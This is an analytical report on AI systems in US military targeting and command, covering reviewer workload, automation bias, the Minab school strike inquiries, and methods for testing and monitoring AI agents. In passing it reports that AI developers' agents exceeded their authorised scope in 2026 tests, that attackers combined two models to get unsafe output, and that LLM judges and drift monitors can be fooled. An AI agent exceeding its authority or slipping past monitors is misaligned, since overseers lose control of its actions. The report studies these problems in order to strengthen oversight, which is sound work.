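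US forces have started to train people for this work. DefenseScoop has reported on National Guard classes on Maven and lessons that teach sailors to build agents. The Marine Corps now requires its units to use an app inside Maven for situation reports. However, learning to operate the software takes less time than gaining the experience to judge it, and today's best validators learned by doing the work themselves.

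Newer soldiers may get less practice than their predecessors. The Army's chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures, and MeriTalk reports that it reduces the demands on senior recruiters. A new recruiter gets an answer immediately, but may miss the conversation in which an older colleague explains why the rule exists and when to question it.

Direct measurements of lost skill among AI-assisted intelligence staffs are hard to find. The closest evidence that Richard and colleagues cite concerns automation in general. More automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people notice less of what is happening and recover less well when the automation fails. These findings give reason to expect trouble in a headquarters, but they don't show how much.

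Regular manual practice would use up little of the time that AI saves. If the 101st Airborne's cyber team did one job in ten by hand, taking 100 hours, and the rest with the agent, taking 15 hours each, the average would be 23.5 hours per job. The team would keep its skill and still save about three-quarters of the original time. Image analysts could also search some pictures before the software adds its boxes, which would reveal objects that the model had missed.

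### Working without the network

These skills matter most when an enemy jams communications or destroys a data centre. An agent that runs on distant computers then becomes unavailable, perhaps while planning a route. A copy on a local computer can keep working, but only with the data it already holds. The display should show in large figures when the last update arrived, because the map looks just as complete after updates stop.

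A headquarters could prepare for a network failure by saving the current picture and plans locally every few minutes, printing the essential ones, and practising with the network switched off. The exercise should begin without warning, since officers who expect it will have copied everything they need. It should also last long enough for the saved picture to become misleading.

Losing the link also cuts the commander off from agents that are still working. Suppose jamming cuts off a drone at 2 p.m. while it has permission to choose its own search area. The commander can no longer veto its choices or send it a new order, but an expiry time stored on board still works. If the permission ends at 3 p.m., the drone then returns to a search pattern the commander approved beforehand. Before take-off, the commander has to weigh the risk that a long limit lets an outdated order run for hours against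 the risk that a short one ends the search just before the drone finds the battery.

Cutting the staff makes such a failure more dangerous. Kaushal and colleagues point out that if a force depends on a small group of operators, an enemy has more reason to attack them, perhaps at home. If only two of forty officers can still plan an air route by hand, a headquarters could lose that ability in a single strike, or because both are asleep when the network goes down.

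## How well people can check fast machine output

While the network is running, software can produce more than a headquarters has time to examine. Commanders rely on the officer who approves a target, route or assessment to catch the software's mistakes. Her chance of catching them depends on what she knows, what she is allowed to reject and how many other items she has to review.

### What a reviewer needs

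Richard and colleagues conclude from research on supervising automated systems that a reviewer needs an accurate idea of how the system behaves and where it fails, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene, and enough time to act before harm results.

Suppose Maven marks a vehicle on the northern road as a launcher. Like Wood's handler, an analyst who knows the model's usual mistakes will double-check a label near a building site, but only if she has followed events closely enough to know the site is there. If she has to telephone a colonel before rejecting a label, she may let a doubtful one pass. With forty more labels waiting, she may not double-check at all. The log shows an approval in each case, so an inspector reading it later cannot tell whether she lacked knowledge, authority or time.

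In the studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues cite, how much time people had was one of the strongest predictors of how well they took over from a machine, and it often mattered more than experience. A force could therefore assign its best analysts to review machine output and still get poor results if it gave them too much to do.

Explanations from the software help less consistently. Showing people more of how a system works usually improves their awareness and performance, but some explanations make them rely on the system too much. This can happen when an explanation is hard to follow, or when it makes a wrong answer sound more plausible.

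### Fourteen minutes or three

In a hypothetical case, 20 people who each work a 12-hour shift supply 240 hours of work a day. If they have to check 1,000 targets a day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each. With 5,000 targets, they have 2.9 minutes for each. Twenty is the size of the US targeting cell in Probasco's comparison, and the two target totals match Manson's estimates of Maven's daily capacity.

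A real team would have less time. If meals, briefings and handovers took a third of each shift, the time per target would fall to 9.6 minutes at the lower total and 1.9 minutes at the higher one. If two people also had to examine every target separately, each would have 4.8 minutes at the lower total and just under a minute at the higher one.

Planning ahead gives reviewers far more time. The same twenty people could spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 fixed targets if they had 100 days before a war. But the earliest checks would be three months old when the war began, and someone would have to recheck those targets for changes.

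### Why queues grow near full load

Dividing hours by targets ignores the time that each target spends waiting. The load on a team of reviewers is:

load = arrival rate ÷ (number of reviewers × review rate)

A thousand targets a day is about 41.7 an hour. If each of the ten people on duty takes 12 minutes per check, the team can complete 50 checks an hour, so the targets take up 83 percent of its capacity.

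A team with a load below 100 percent can keep up in the long run, but targets still have to wait because they arrive in bunches and some take longer to check than others. A team with spare capacity soon clears the backlog, while a team near full load is still working through one bunch when the next arrives. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that targets arrive at random, check times vary widely, and ten reviewers share one queue.

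| Average length of a check | Load | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69 percent | Under 1 minute |
| 12 minutes | 83 percent | 3.5 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 90 percent | 9 minutes |
| 14 minutes | 97 percent | 45 minutes |
| 14.4 minutes | 100 percent | Keeps growing |

Lengthening each check from 13 minutes to 14 makes the average wait five times as long. Cutting it from 14 minutes to 12 shortens the wait by more than 40 minutes, which matters if a launcher is about to drive away. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to hurry, even if nobody orders them to look less carefully.

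At 5,000 targets a day, the same team is fully occupied if checks average 2.9 minutes. If checks averaged 14 minutes, the work would require at least 98 people, and more to keep the queue short.

### How many systems one person can watch

Some reviewers supervise systems that are already running, such as drones that choose their own search areas. Researchers who study the supervision of robots use a simple formula for how many one person can handle:

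span of control = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If a drone can safely run alone for 20 minutes and each check takes four minutes, one officer can supervise up to six drones, because she can check the other five in the 20 minutes before she must return to the first.

Six drones is an upper limit, because it assumes that they need her one after another. If three need her at once, the last waits eight minutes. If she needs an extra minute each time to remember what a drone was doing, she can supervise only five. The bigger problem is that the safe time changes with events. In an attack it might fall to two minutes. The formula then gives 1.5, so she can properly supervise only one drone just when the commander most wants all six.

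The formula is harder to apply to AI agents than to drones. A drone that flies in circles wastes fuel at a known rate, but we may not know how long an agent can run before a wrong inference reaches the operational picture. An agent that passes work to other agents also gives the officer more systems to supervise than she first counted. The formula also assumes that every check is effective, which experiments need to test.

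### What people lose by watching

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Some participants decided by hand, some shared the decision with the program, and some left it entirely to the program. When the program failed, those who had relied on it most understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Those who had kept part of the decision lost less awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching it.

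Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They confirmed that people recover less well from a failure when more is automated, and found that this harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. In the missile battery example, software that marks the launchers would reduce the staff's readiness less than software that also picks the route. The experiments support keeping planners involved in choosing routes, but they predate agents built on language models and so do not establish how much involvement is enough.

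### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little, and both errors have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification, together with a habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

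Horowitz and Kahn studied both excessive distrust of AI and over-reliance on it in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI distrusted it slightly too much. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced.

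This pattern suggests that a short introduction to Maven could make soldiers worse reviewers by giving them confidence before they know its limits. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, so their study cannot show that a course would have this effect. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI, so the upper end of the curve reflects familiarity and use more than tested understanding.

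Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers told participants that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing.

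| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5 percent | 11.6 percent |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5 percent | 11.7 percent |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6 percent | 11.4 percent |
| From an AI | 6.5 percent | 12.1 percent |
| From a human analyst | 6.1 percent | 11.1 percent |

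The overall rates of changed answers are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the ratio is similar. The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was, and distinguished little between an AI and a person. The public did not respond clearly to either factor. In the easier rounds, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help.

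Skill at recognising aircraft could also explain much of the difference. The group that scored 52 percent in practice did hardly better than chance, since there were only two possible answers, and so had good reason to take advice. The cadets were right three times in four and had good reason to keep their own answers. Public exposure to AI also increased greatly in the three years between the surveys.

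Conditions in a headquarters would probably produce more automation bias than this experiment did. The cadets chose an answer before receiving advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box straight away. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. The cadets also finished in a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to test how they would perform at the end of a 12-hour shift.

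The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A fielded system should be wrong much less often, which makes each error harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Finally, the experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst who reviews only the vehicles that Maven has marked cannot catch any that it missed.

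### When a person and a machine do worse together

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system can lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision-making tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

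A reviewer can catch most of the software's errors and still make the result less accurate. Suppose the software correctly identifies 90 of 100 vehicles. The reviewer corrects six of its ten mistakes but also changes seven of its correct identifications to wrong ones. Together they identify 89 vehicles correctly, one fewer than the software alone.

For targeting, however, a force needs to count wrong strikes and delayed strikes separately, because an accuracy score treats them as equal. If all six of her corrections stopped strikes on civilian trucks, and all seven of her mistakes sent launchers back for another look, most commanders should prefer the pair to the software alone. A force also has to decide how many delayed strikes it will accept to prevent a wrong one. The US Air Force's DASH experiments cannot inform this choice because they left out scores for people and software working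 together.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, a report for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) wrote that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told him they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

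The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later press coverage, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

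The officers' account is evidence that some reviewers worked this way, but it does not show how many did or how often they rejected a name. The military described the procedure its analysts must follow but did not publish how long they took or how many targets they refused. The two accounts may also conflict less than they appear to, because commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and required an independent check, while officers in practice spent 20 seconds on it.

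If the 20-second figure is accurate, a shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation for it. Checking all 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 hours, less than one day's work for the team of twenty in the time budget. In two weeks, that team could have spent more than five minutes on each name. Some decisions may have been urgent because a target had just been located, but reviewers could have checked whether the person belonged to an armed group long before then. Confirming that the person is a man does not test the software's main output, his classification as a militant.

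### What the Minab inquiries establish

The strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war has prompted two official inquiries. The Pentagon began one in March 2026 and had nearly finished it several months before October. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials then intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

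Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. The school's record, with its outdated military classification, went into Maven with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise, which may be why some staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence. If so, these reviewers misunderstood the system, and more time alone would not have corrected that.

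People had classified the site years earlier, and the software carried their error forward quickly. The accounts do not suggest that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks. AI reportedly sped up the selection of a wrong record and gave some staff the false impression that the record had been checked. This finding is narrower than "AI chose the school" but still serious, because any other outdated record could pass through in the same way.

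A United Nations fact-finding mission that examined the strike separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States' failure to update its targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission drew on satellite pictures, photographs, videos and interviews, but it is not a court, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Officers using paper files could have failed in the same way, so the finding is not evidence for or against a role for AI.

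How much a review could have achieved depends partly on the satellite picture the targeting officials used. Free Press Journal, summarising The New York Times, writes that it was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial pictures had shown the school's football field the year before. If the officials' picture was older than reported, an extra hour studying it would not have revealed the school, but two minutes with a recent picture might have saved the children. If the school was visible and nobody recognised it, more time could have helped.

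A specialist review might also have helped. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Its checks, which include mapping the civilians around a site, had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether the checks would have raised doubts about the school.

### How approval becomes routine

Diligent people can also drift into approving everything. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an officer reviews 50 in a shift, she gets a wrong one every four shifts on average. The software is right every other time she checks, so a quick glance seems to work as well as a careful look.

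Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents. The agents keep asking for permission, and users stop paying close attention to what they are permitting. Users also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan states or that an answer with citations is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues argue from existing studies, several of them about programmers, and report no new experiment. An intelligence officer could easily assume, in the same way, that an assessment is accurate because it lists its sources.

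More reliable software can make people worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old model is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, so that 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong but approved. If a new model is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of its errors, that share is 0.8 percent. Cutting the model's errors by four-fifths would then reduce approved errors by only one-fifth.

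Approval rates do not show how well people check a system's output. Richard and colleagues point out that the rate rises when the system improves, but also when people stop looking. Once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train the next version on users' responses, careless approvals could reinforce the software's mistakes.

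### Planting errors

Airports test whether screeners are still paying attention by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A headquarters could similarly test its reviewers by adding 20 known false targets to a day's list of 1,000.

If reviewers rejected 14 of the 20 planted errors, they would have caught 70 percent. If they had also rejected seven real errors, there were probably about ten among the real targets, and about three got through. An approval rate cannot provide this estimate. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough: the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about half to 85 percent, so the staff should combine results from several days. Planted errors would also make mistakes more common, which should help reviewers notice the real ones.

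The test works only if the planted errors resemble those the force fears. A crudely mislabelled truck would not show whether reviewers could prevent another Minab. To test that, the staff could plant a site listed as a barracks in an old record but shown as a clinic in a recent picture. They would also need software that removes every planted target before it can reach a firing unit, whatever the reviewer decides. If that software failed, the unit could strike a planted target.

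### Recording rejections and sampling approvals

Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and documenting their reasons. If ten rejections mentioned pipe trucks, developers would know what to fix. But if an officer has to write an explanation only when she rejects a target, rejecting takes more work than approving, and she will notice the difference when the queue is long. A fairer rule would require a short reason for every rejection and for a random sample of approvals.

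A second team could also re-examine some approvals thoroughly. Suppose it spends ten hours a day checking 20 randomly chosen targets, or 30 minutes on each. If 2 percent of the approved targets are wrong, the team has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one error on a given day and a 94 percent chance over a week. It should form its own view before it sees the first reviewer's decision, and it should use a newer image if one exists.

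Sampling shows whether review is getting worse, but it cannot replace checking each target before a strike, because most wrong targets will fall outside the sample. The second team could also check the riskiest cases, such as sites near homes or records that nobody has updated for years, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random sample so that they don't make the error rate look worse than it is.

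Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Rotation takes few resources, though each new reviewer needs time to learn the situation.

### Limiting the output

A headquarters can also limit how many recommendations reach its reviewers. If it wants each check to last 12 minutes and each target to wait only a few minutes for review, the team of twenty can handle about 1,000 targets a day. Software that finds 5,000 would have to hold back the other 4,000 until a reviewer was free.

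With the limit, the most important launcher may be among the 4,000 held back. Software would probably choose what to hold back, so the staff should also check a random few of those. A fixed limit makes no sense for defence against incoming missiles, when waiting for a reviewer could lead to more deaths than a false alarm. It suits buildings and other fixed targets much better, because they will still be there the next day.

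The other remedies depend on this limit or on a larger staff. With 1,000 real targets and 20 planted ones, 12-minute checks take 204 hours a day. The second team's sample brings the total to 214 hours, which just fits into the 240 available if reviewers spend little time on meals and meetings. With 5,000 targets, the 12-minute checks alone would take 1,000 hours. Planted errors could still show how many mistakes were getting through, but the reviewers would have no time to act on the results. If only the commander can raise the limit, and the log records each increase, an inquiry can at least establish who decided to allow only three minutes per target.

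## What testing can show about AI agents in command

When reviewers have only a few minutes for each item, a commander depends more on what testers learned about the software before he received it. Testers can learn much less in advance about an AI agent than about an image-recognition model.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reasoning for why those observations apply to the system in use.

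The claim might be that an agent tracking the SA-20 battery reports at least 90 percent of the battery's moves within 20 minutes. The evidence might be an exercise in which it reported 93 of 100 moves in time. The argument would be that a real operation is similar enough to the exercise because the agent is unchanged and has the same sources, and the enemy hides about as well.

Testers can easily make this argument for an army radio, because every radio of that model works much like the one they tested. But an agent might query an allied database that nobody had connected during the exercise, or rely on a conclusion it stored last week. The result of 93 out of 100 would then be a poor guide to Thursday's operation, even though it accurately described the exercise. Richard and colleagues see the main danger as a force appearing to have an assurance case because it has a clear claim and plenty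 of evidence, when nobody has examined the argument.

Testing is also separate from the decision to field a system. An outside authority usually makes that decision, weighing the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. It may reasonably field an agent with a weak assurance case when the need is urgent, but it is then accepting a risk and should not tell commanders that testing has removed the risk.

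### The review of 240 testing practices

To see how far existing methods apply to agents, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices, including methods, metrics and required procedures. They then identified what these methods assume about the system under test, and kept the eight assumptions that a description stated or directly implied.

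A comparison of these eight assumptions with seven properties from research on agents found that the properties weaken all eight. An agent can keep a memory between sessions, change its priorities as events develop, gain new tools after approval, devise actions that nobody listed, choose its own sources, accumulate small variations from step to step, and pass work to other agents.

| What established methods assume | How an agent weakens it |
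|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new actions from the tools it has |
| Testers know what kinds of input the system will receive | It picks its own sources while running |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | It gains tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can link one run to another |
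| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without new software |
| The objective stays the same in testing and use | It reorders its priorities |
| Parts behave much the same together as separately | Agents interpret one another's free-form messages |
| A person can supervise the system and step in | It adapts and delegates, leaving less time to understand and intervene |

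The first assumption matters because testers can never try everything. For example, the planning software might move a maintenance unit or remove the unit protecting the main attack. A tester who put both actions in a class called "reassigns one unit" could try the harmless one and never see the disastrous one.

Two models that appear safe when tested separately can be unsafe together. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two language models each gave an attacker unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 percent of the time. Because the attacker was deliberately exploiting the combination, the figure does not predict how often cooperating military agents would fail.

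The review is limited to public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Official frameworks also leave out much of what experienced testers do. Richard and colleagues interviewed a dozen specialists to add context, but found them through personal contacts. They ran no trials and inferred most of the difficulties from descriptions of the methods and of agents, so the number 240 reflects how widely they searched rather than how often agents fail. Their review is good evidence that published methods lack a sound argument when applied to agents, but it does not establish that any particular agent is unsafe.

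### Ten steps at 95 percent

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to turn a report about the battery into a recommended route, and each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Four runs in ten would contain at least one error, although each step looks reliable by itself.

An agent's errors are not independent, however, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Suppose the agent mistakes a three-day-old position for a current one in the second step. It sends a drone to the old site, finds it empty, concludes that the battery has left the area and recommends the northern route. Every later step is reasonable given the mistake, so a tester who scored the steps one at a time might mark nine of the ten as correct.

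Errors can also cluster in a few runs. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the agent picks a good database and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. In the tenth it picks an outdated one, and each step succeeds only 59 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but 81 percent of runs now have no errors.

| How the errors fall, at an average of 95 percent per step | Runs without an error |
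|---|---|
| No run ever contains more than one | 50 percent |
| Independently | 60 percent |
| Mostly in the one run in ten with a bad database | 81 percent |
| All ten steps always fail together | 95 percent |

Testers therefore have to run the whole job many times to find out how often it succeeds, because they cannot work this out from the success rates of its steps.

When test runs are linked, the result can look more precise than it is. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 independent runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. But if the runs come in ten groups of ten, and a shared memory makes all the runs in a group succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent results and the margin is about 30 points.

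### An agent that changes while its software stays the same

Memory also makes old test results unreliable. Suppose testers approve an agent in September, when its memory is empty. Over the next month it requests 30 drone pictures of the western valley and finds nothing in them. It stores the conclusion that the valley is quiet and stops requesting pictures. When the battery moves there in October, the agent does not check the valley, although it would have done so when it was tested.

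Nobody has installed an update, so the force's records still list the approved version. Under rules that require new tests only after a declared change, the agent does not have to be retested. Wiping its memory would restore the agent that the testers approved, but would also erase anything useful it had learned.

Richard and colleagues describe a method that keeps the task and tools the same while testers vary the contents of the agent's memory. They could give one copy of the agent an empty memory, another a month of real observations and a third some planted falsehoods. If only the copy with the empty memory looks in the western valley, the testers know that the contents of memory kept the others from looking there. They cannot try every memory an agent might acquire, so they would learn how strongly memory affects the agent but not how it will behave next month.

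### Claims that testers can still support

According to Richard and colleagues, the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They think testers could support narrower claims if several new methods mature.

Testers could claim only that the agent can do a narrow job, such as suggesting routes for supply aircraft in one region using five named sources. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and test it within those conditions. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy can push the agent outside the tested conditions, for example by jamming three of its five sources. The declared limits then help only if the software or the staff notice the change and stop relying on the agent.

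Testers can check the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. An agent that reads an outdated position may still recommend a safe route by luck. A rule such as "no route without a position less than an hour old" would catch this, even if the agent worded its answer differently each run.

Some mistakes take judgement to detect, and people need a long time to read thousands of records. Testers can use a second language model as a judge to grade the records, but research that Richard and colleagues cite found that no such judge did well on every type of task and that rewording the grading instructions changed the verdicts. When experimenters altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions the same, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 percent. These judges are more useful for finding suspicious runs for people to read than for certifying an agent.

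Testers can make firmer claims about an agent when a program checks each action it requests and enforces limits. That program can be simple and fixed, so established testing methods suit it much better than they suit the agent. If every command has to pass through it, testers can claim that the agent cannot re-aim the airfield radar, however badly it reasons. The permitted actions may still be bad, since an agent allowed to suggest any route can suggest a terrible one.

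Finally, testers can measure how much results vary when the agent repeats a task with the same model, tools and starting memory. This takes many runs. After 60 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 5 percent, and lowering that upper limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. Measuring variation also helps a buyer judge claims of improvement. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

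Running 40 kinds of situation 300 times each would produce 12,000 records. Computers can produce them in parallel, but reading them all at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours. Ten testers working 40 hours a week would need five weeks, longer than the 30 days the Pentagon allows for adopting a new model. They would have to read a sample instead, and would miss some rare failures.

### Monitoring in service and approvals that expire

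Because an agent can change during use, Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field it must be continually revisited. Most existing monitoring tracks a system's input data, such as whether images contain more snow than before. For an agent, staff would also track its behavior, including which sources it queries and in what order. They would record the normal range of that behavior during testing and investigate when the agent left it.

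A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior can miss a slow change. If an agent uses 20 sources for each intelligence picture in September and drops one a week, no single week looks unusual, but after ten weeks it uses only half of them. Comparing each week with September would reveal the decline.

The staff could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, including its starting memory, and give it a sample of the live inputs. The frozen copy would still request pictures of the western valley, and the staff would notice the difference. Someone would then have to investigate which version is right, because the comparison cannot establish that. The working agent may have learned that autumn floods make the valley impassable.

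An approval should therefore expire on a set date or when something important changes, such as the model, the available tools or the agent's behaviour. Someone also has to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and decide whether to renew the approval. US rules for medical devices let manufacturers seek advance approval for a limited range of later changes, and a similar arrangement would save a force from repeating every test after a small update. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests. A force also needs a plan for an approval that lapses in the middle of an operation. A sensible default would let the agent keep making suggestions but stop it from acting on them.

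The US Army's cyber command, which started developing AI agents for a few jobs in April 2026, has begun to expand their authority in stages. People check the agents' work daily, and the command plans to let the agents do more on their own as they demonstrate what they can do, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In October, its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work. None of the agents had strayed so far, he said, crediting a "tight framework", as The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports.

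Testing agents under tight limits is a sensible way to gather evidence, but a clean record shows much more about how the agents behave within those limits than about what they would do with more freedom. AI developers' own agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests during 2026, so the Army has good reason to check before it loosens the limits. It could let the agents propose actions in a closed test network and count how many the current limits would have blocked.

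### Fast fielding and the capacity to evaluate

The case for fielding agents quickly rests partly on the risks of waiting. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that attackers will use the technology whatever rules the United States adopts.

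Delay in fielding an agent can do harm. If a staff misses ten of every 100 launcher moves and an agent would miss only four, each month without the agent leaves troops exposed to attacks they could have avoided. But the staff needs some testing to learn whether the agent would miss four moves or fourteen.

Supporters of rapid adoption also argue that use reveals faults that testers never thought of. This is a strong argument. For example, soldiers noticed one of Maven's models getting worse as the weather changed. In a letter about Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster, Owen West and Max Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They wrote that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones were expanded and which were cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition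 Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Finding faults through use works better for robots than for command software, because everyone notices when a drone crashes. If an agent stops monitoring the western valley, the map looks normal until the battery fires. To find such a fault during use, someone has to compare the agent's map with independent information, which requires the same skilled people as testing.

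The Pentagon seems to have too few evaluators. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not added enough evaluation staff or infrastructure to match its larger roster of AI suppliers. A board set up under its January 2026 strategy can waive testing requirements that are not in law. In June a presidential memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but it did not assign the work to an office or direct any funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that haste can backfire, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, so the public has not seen even the limited evidence those would provide.

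Kane and Chaudhry are arguing for more investment, but an official audit supports part of their case. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, put the Pentagon's reported uses of AI at 378. The Pentagon division that promotes safe and trustworthy AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The division is not the Pentagon's main testing organisation, so these figures are only indirect evidence of a shortage of testers.

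GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a careful team should find some. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and clarify who is responsible for what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

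The Pentagon has a project called Ender's Foundry to speed up AI-enabled simulation and testing, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Simulation could produce thousands of runs cheaply, but testers would still have to show that the simulated enemy hides and deceives like a real one.

A force with few testers should assign them first to the agents whose mistakes are hardest to notice or reverse. An agent that summarises supply reports can go into use quickly if its readers know the subject and can correct it. An agent that decides which valleys drones search should have to find launchers that testers have hidden before it goes into use, even though some real launchers may go unseen during the tests.

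## Laws, policies and contracts on human decisions

An AI agent that decides which valleys drones search can influence who comes under attack, yet most rules on military autonomy do not cover it because it does not fire weapons. Critics argue that these rules concentrate on the use of weapons, while machines take over more of the intelligence and planning beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that AI is becoming part of how forces acquire, filter and act on knowledge. The criticism applies fairly well to US weapons policy, supplier contracts and UN diplomacy, but much less to the law of war, because that law also covers the intelligence behind an attack.

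### What the law of attack requires of intelligence

An attacker has three main duties under the law of war: distinction, proportionality and precaution. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of all three duties as binding custom.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. An officer can comply only if she knows what an object is, and in Maven Smart System the identification may start with a yellow box drawn by an image model. When there is doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a school is not in military use. An officer who trusts an outdated record, like the one behind the Minab strike, has no doubt and so would not apply the presumption.

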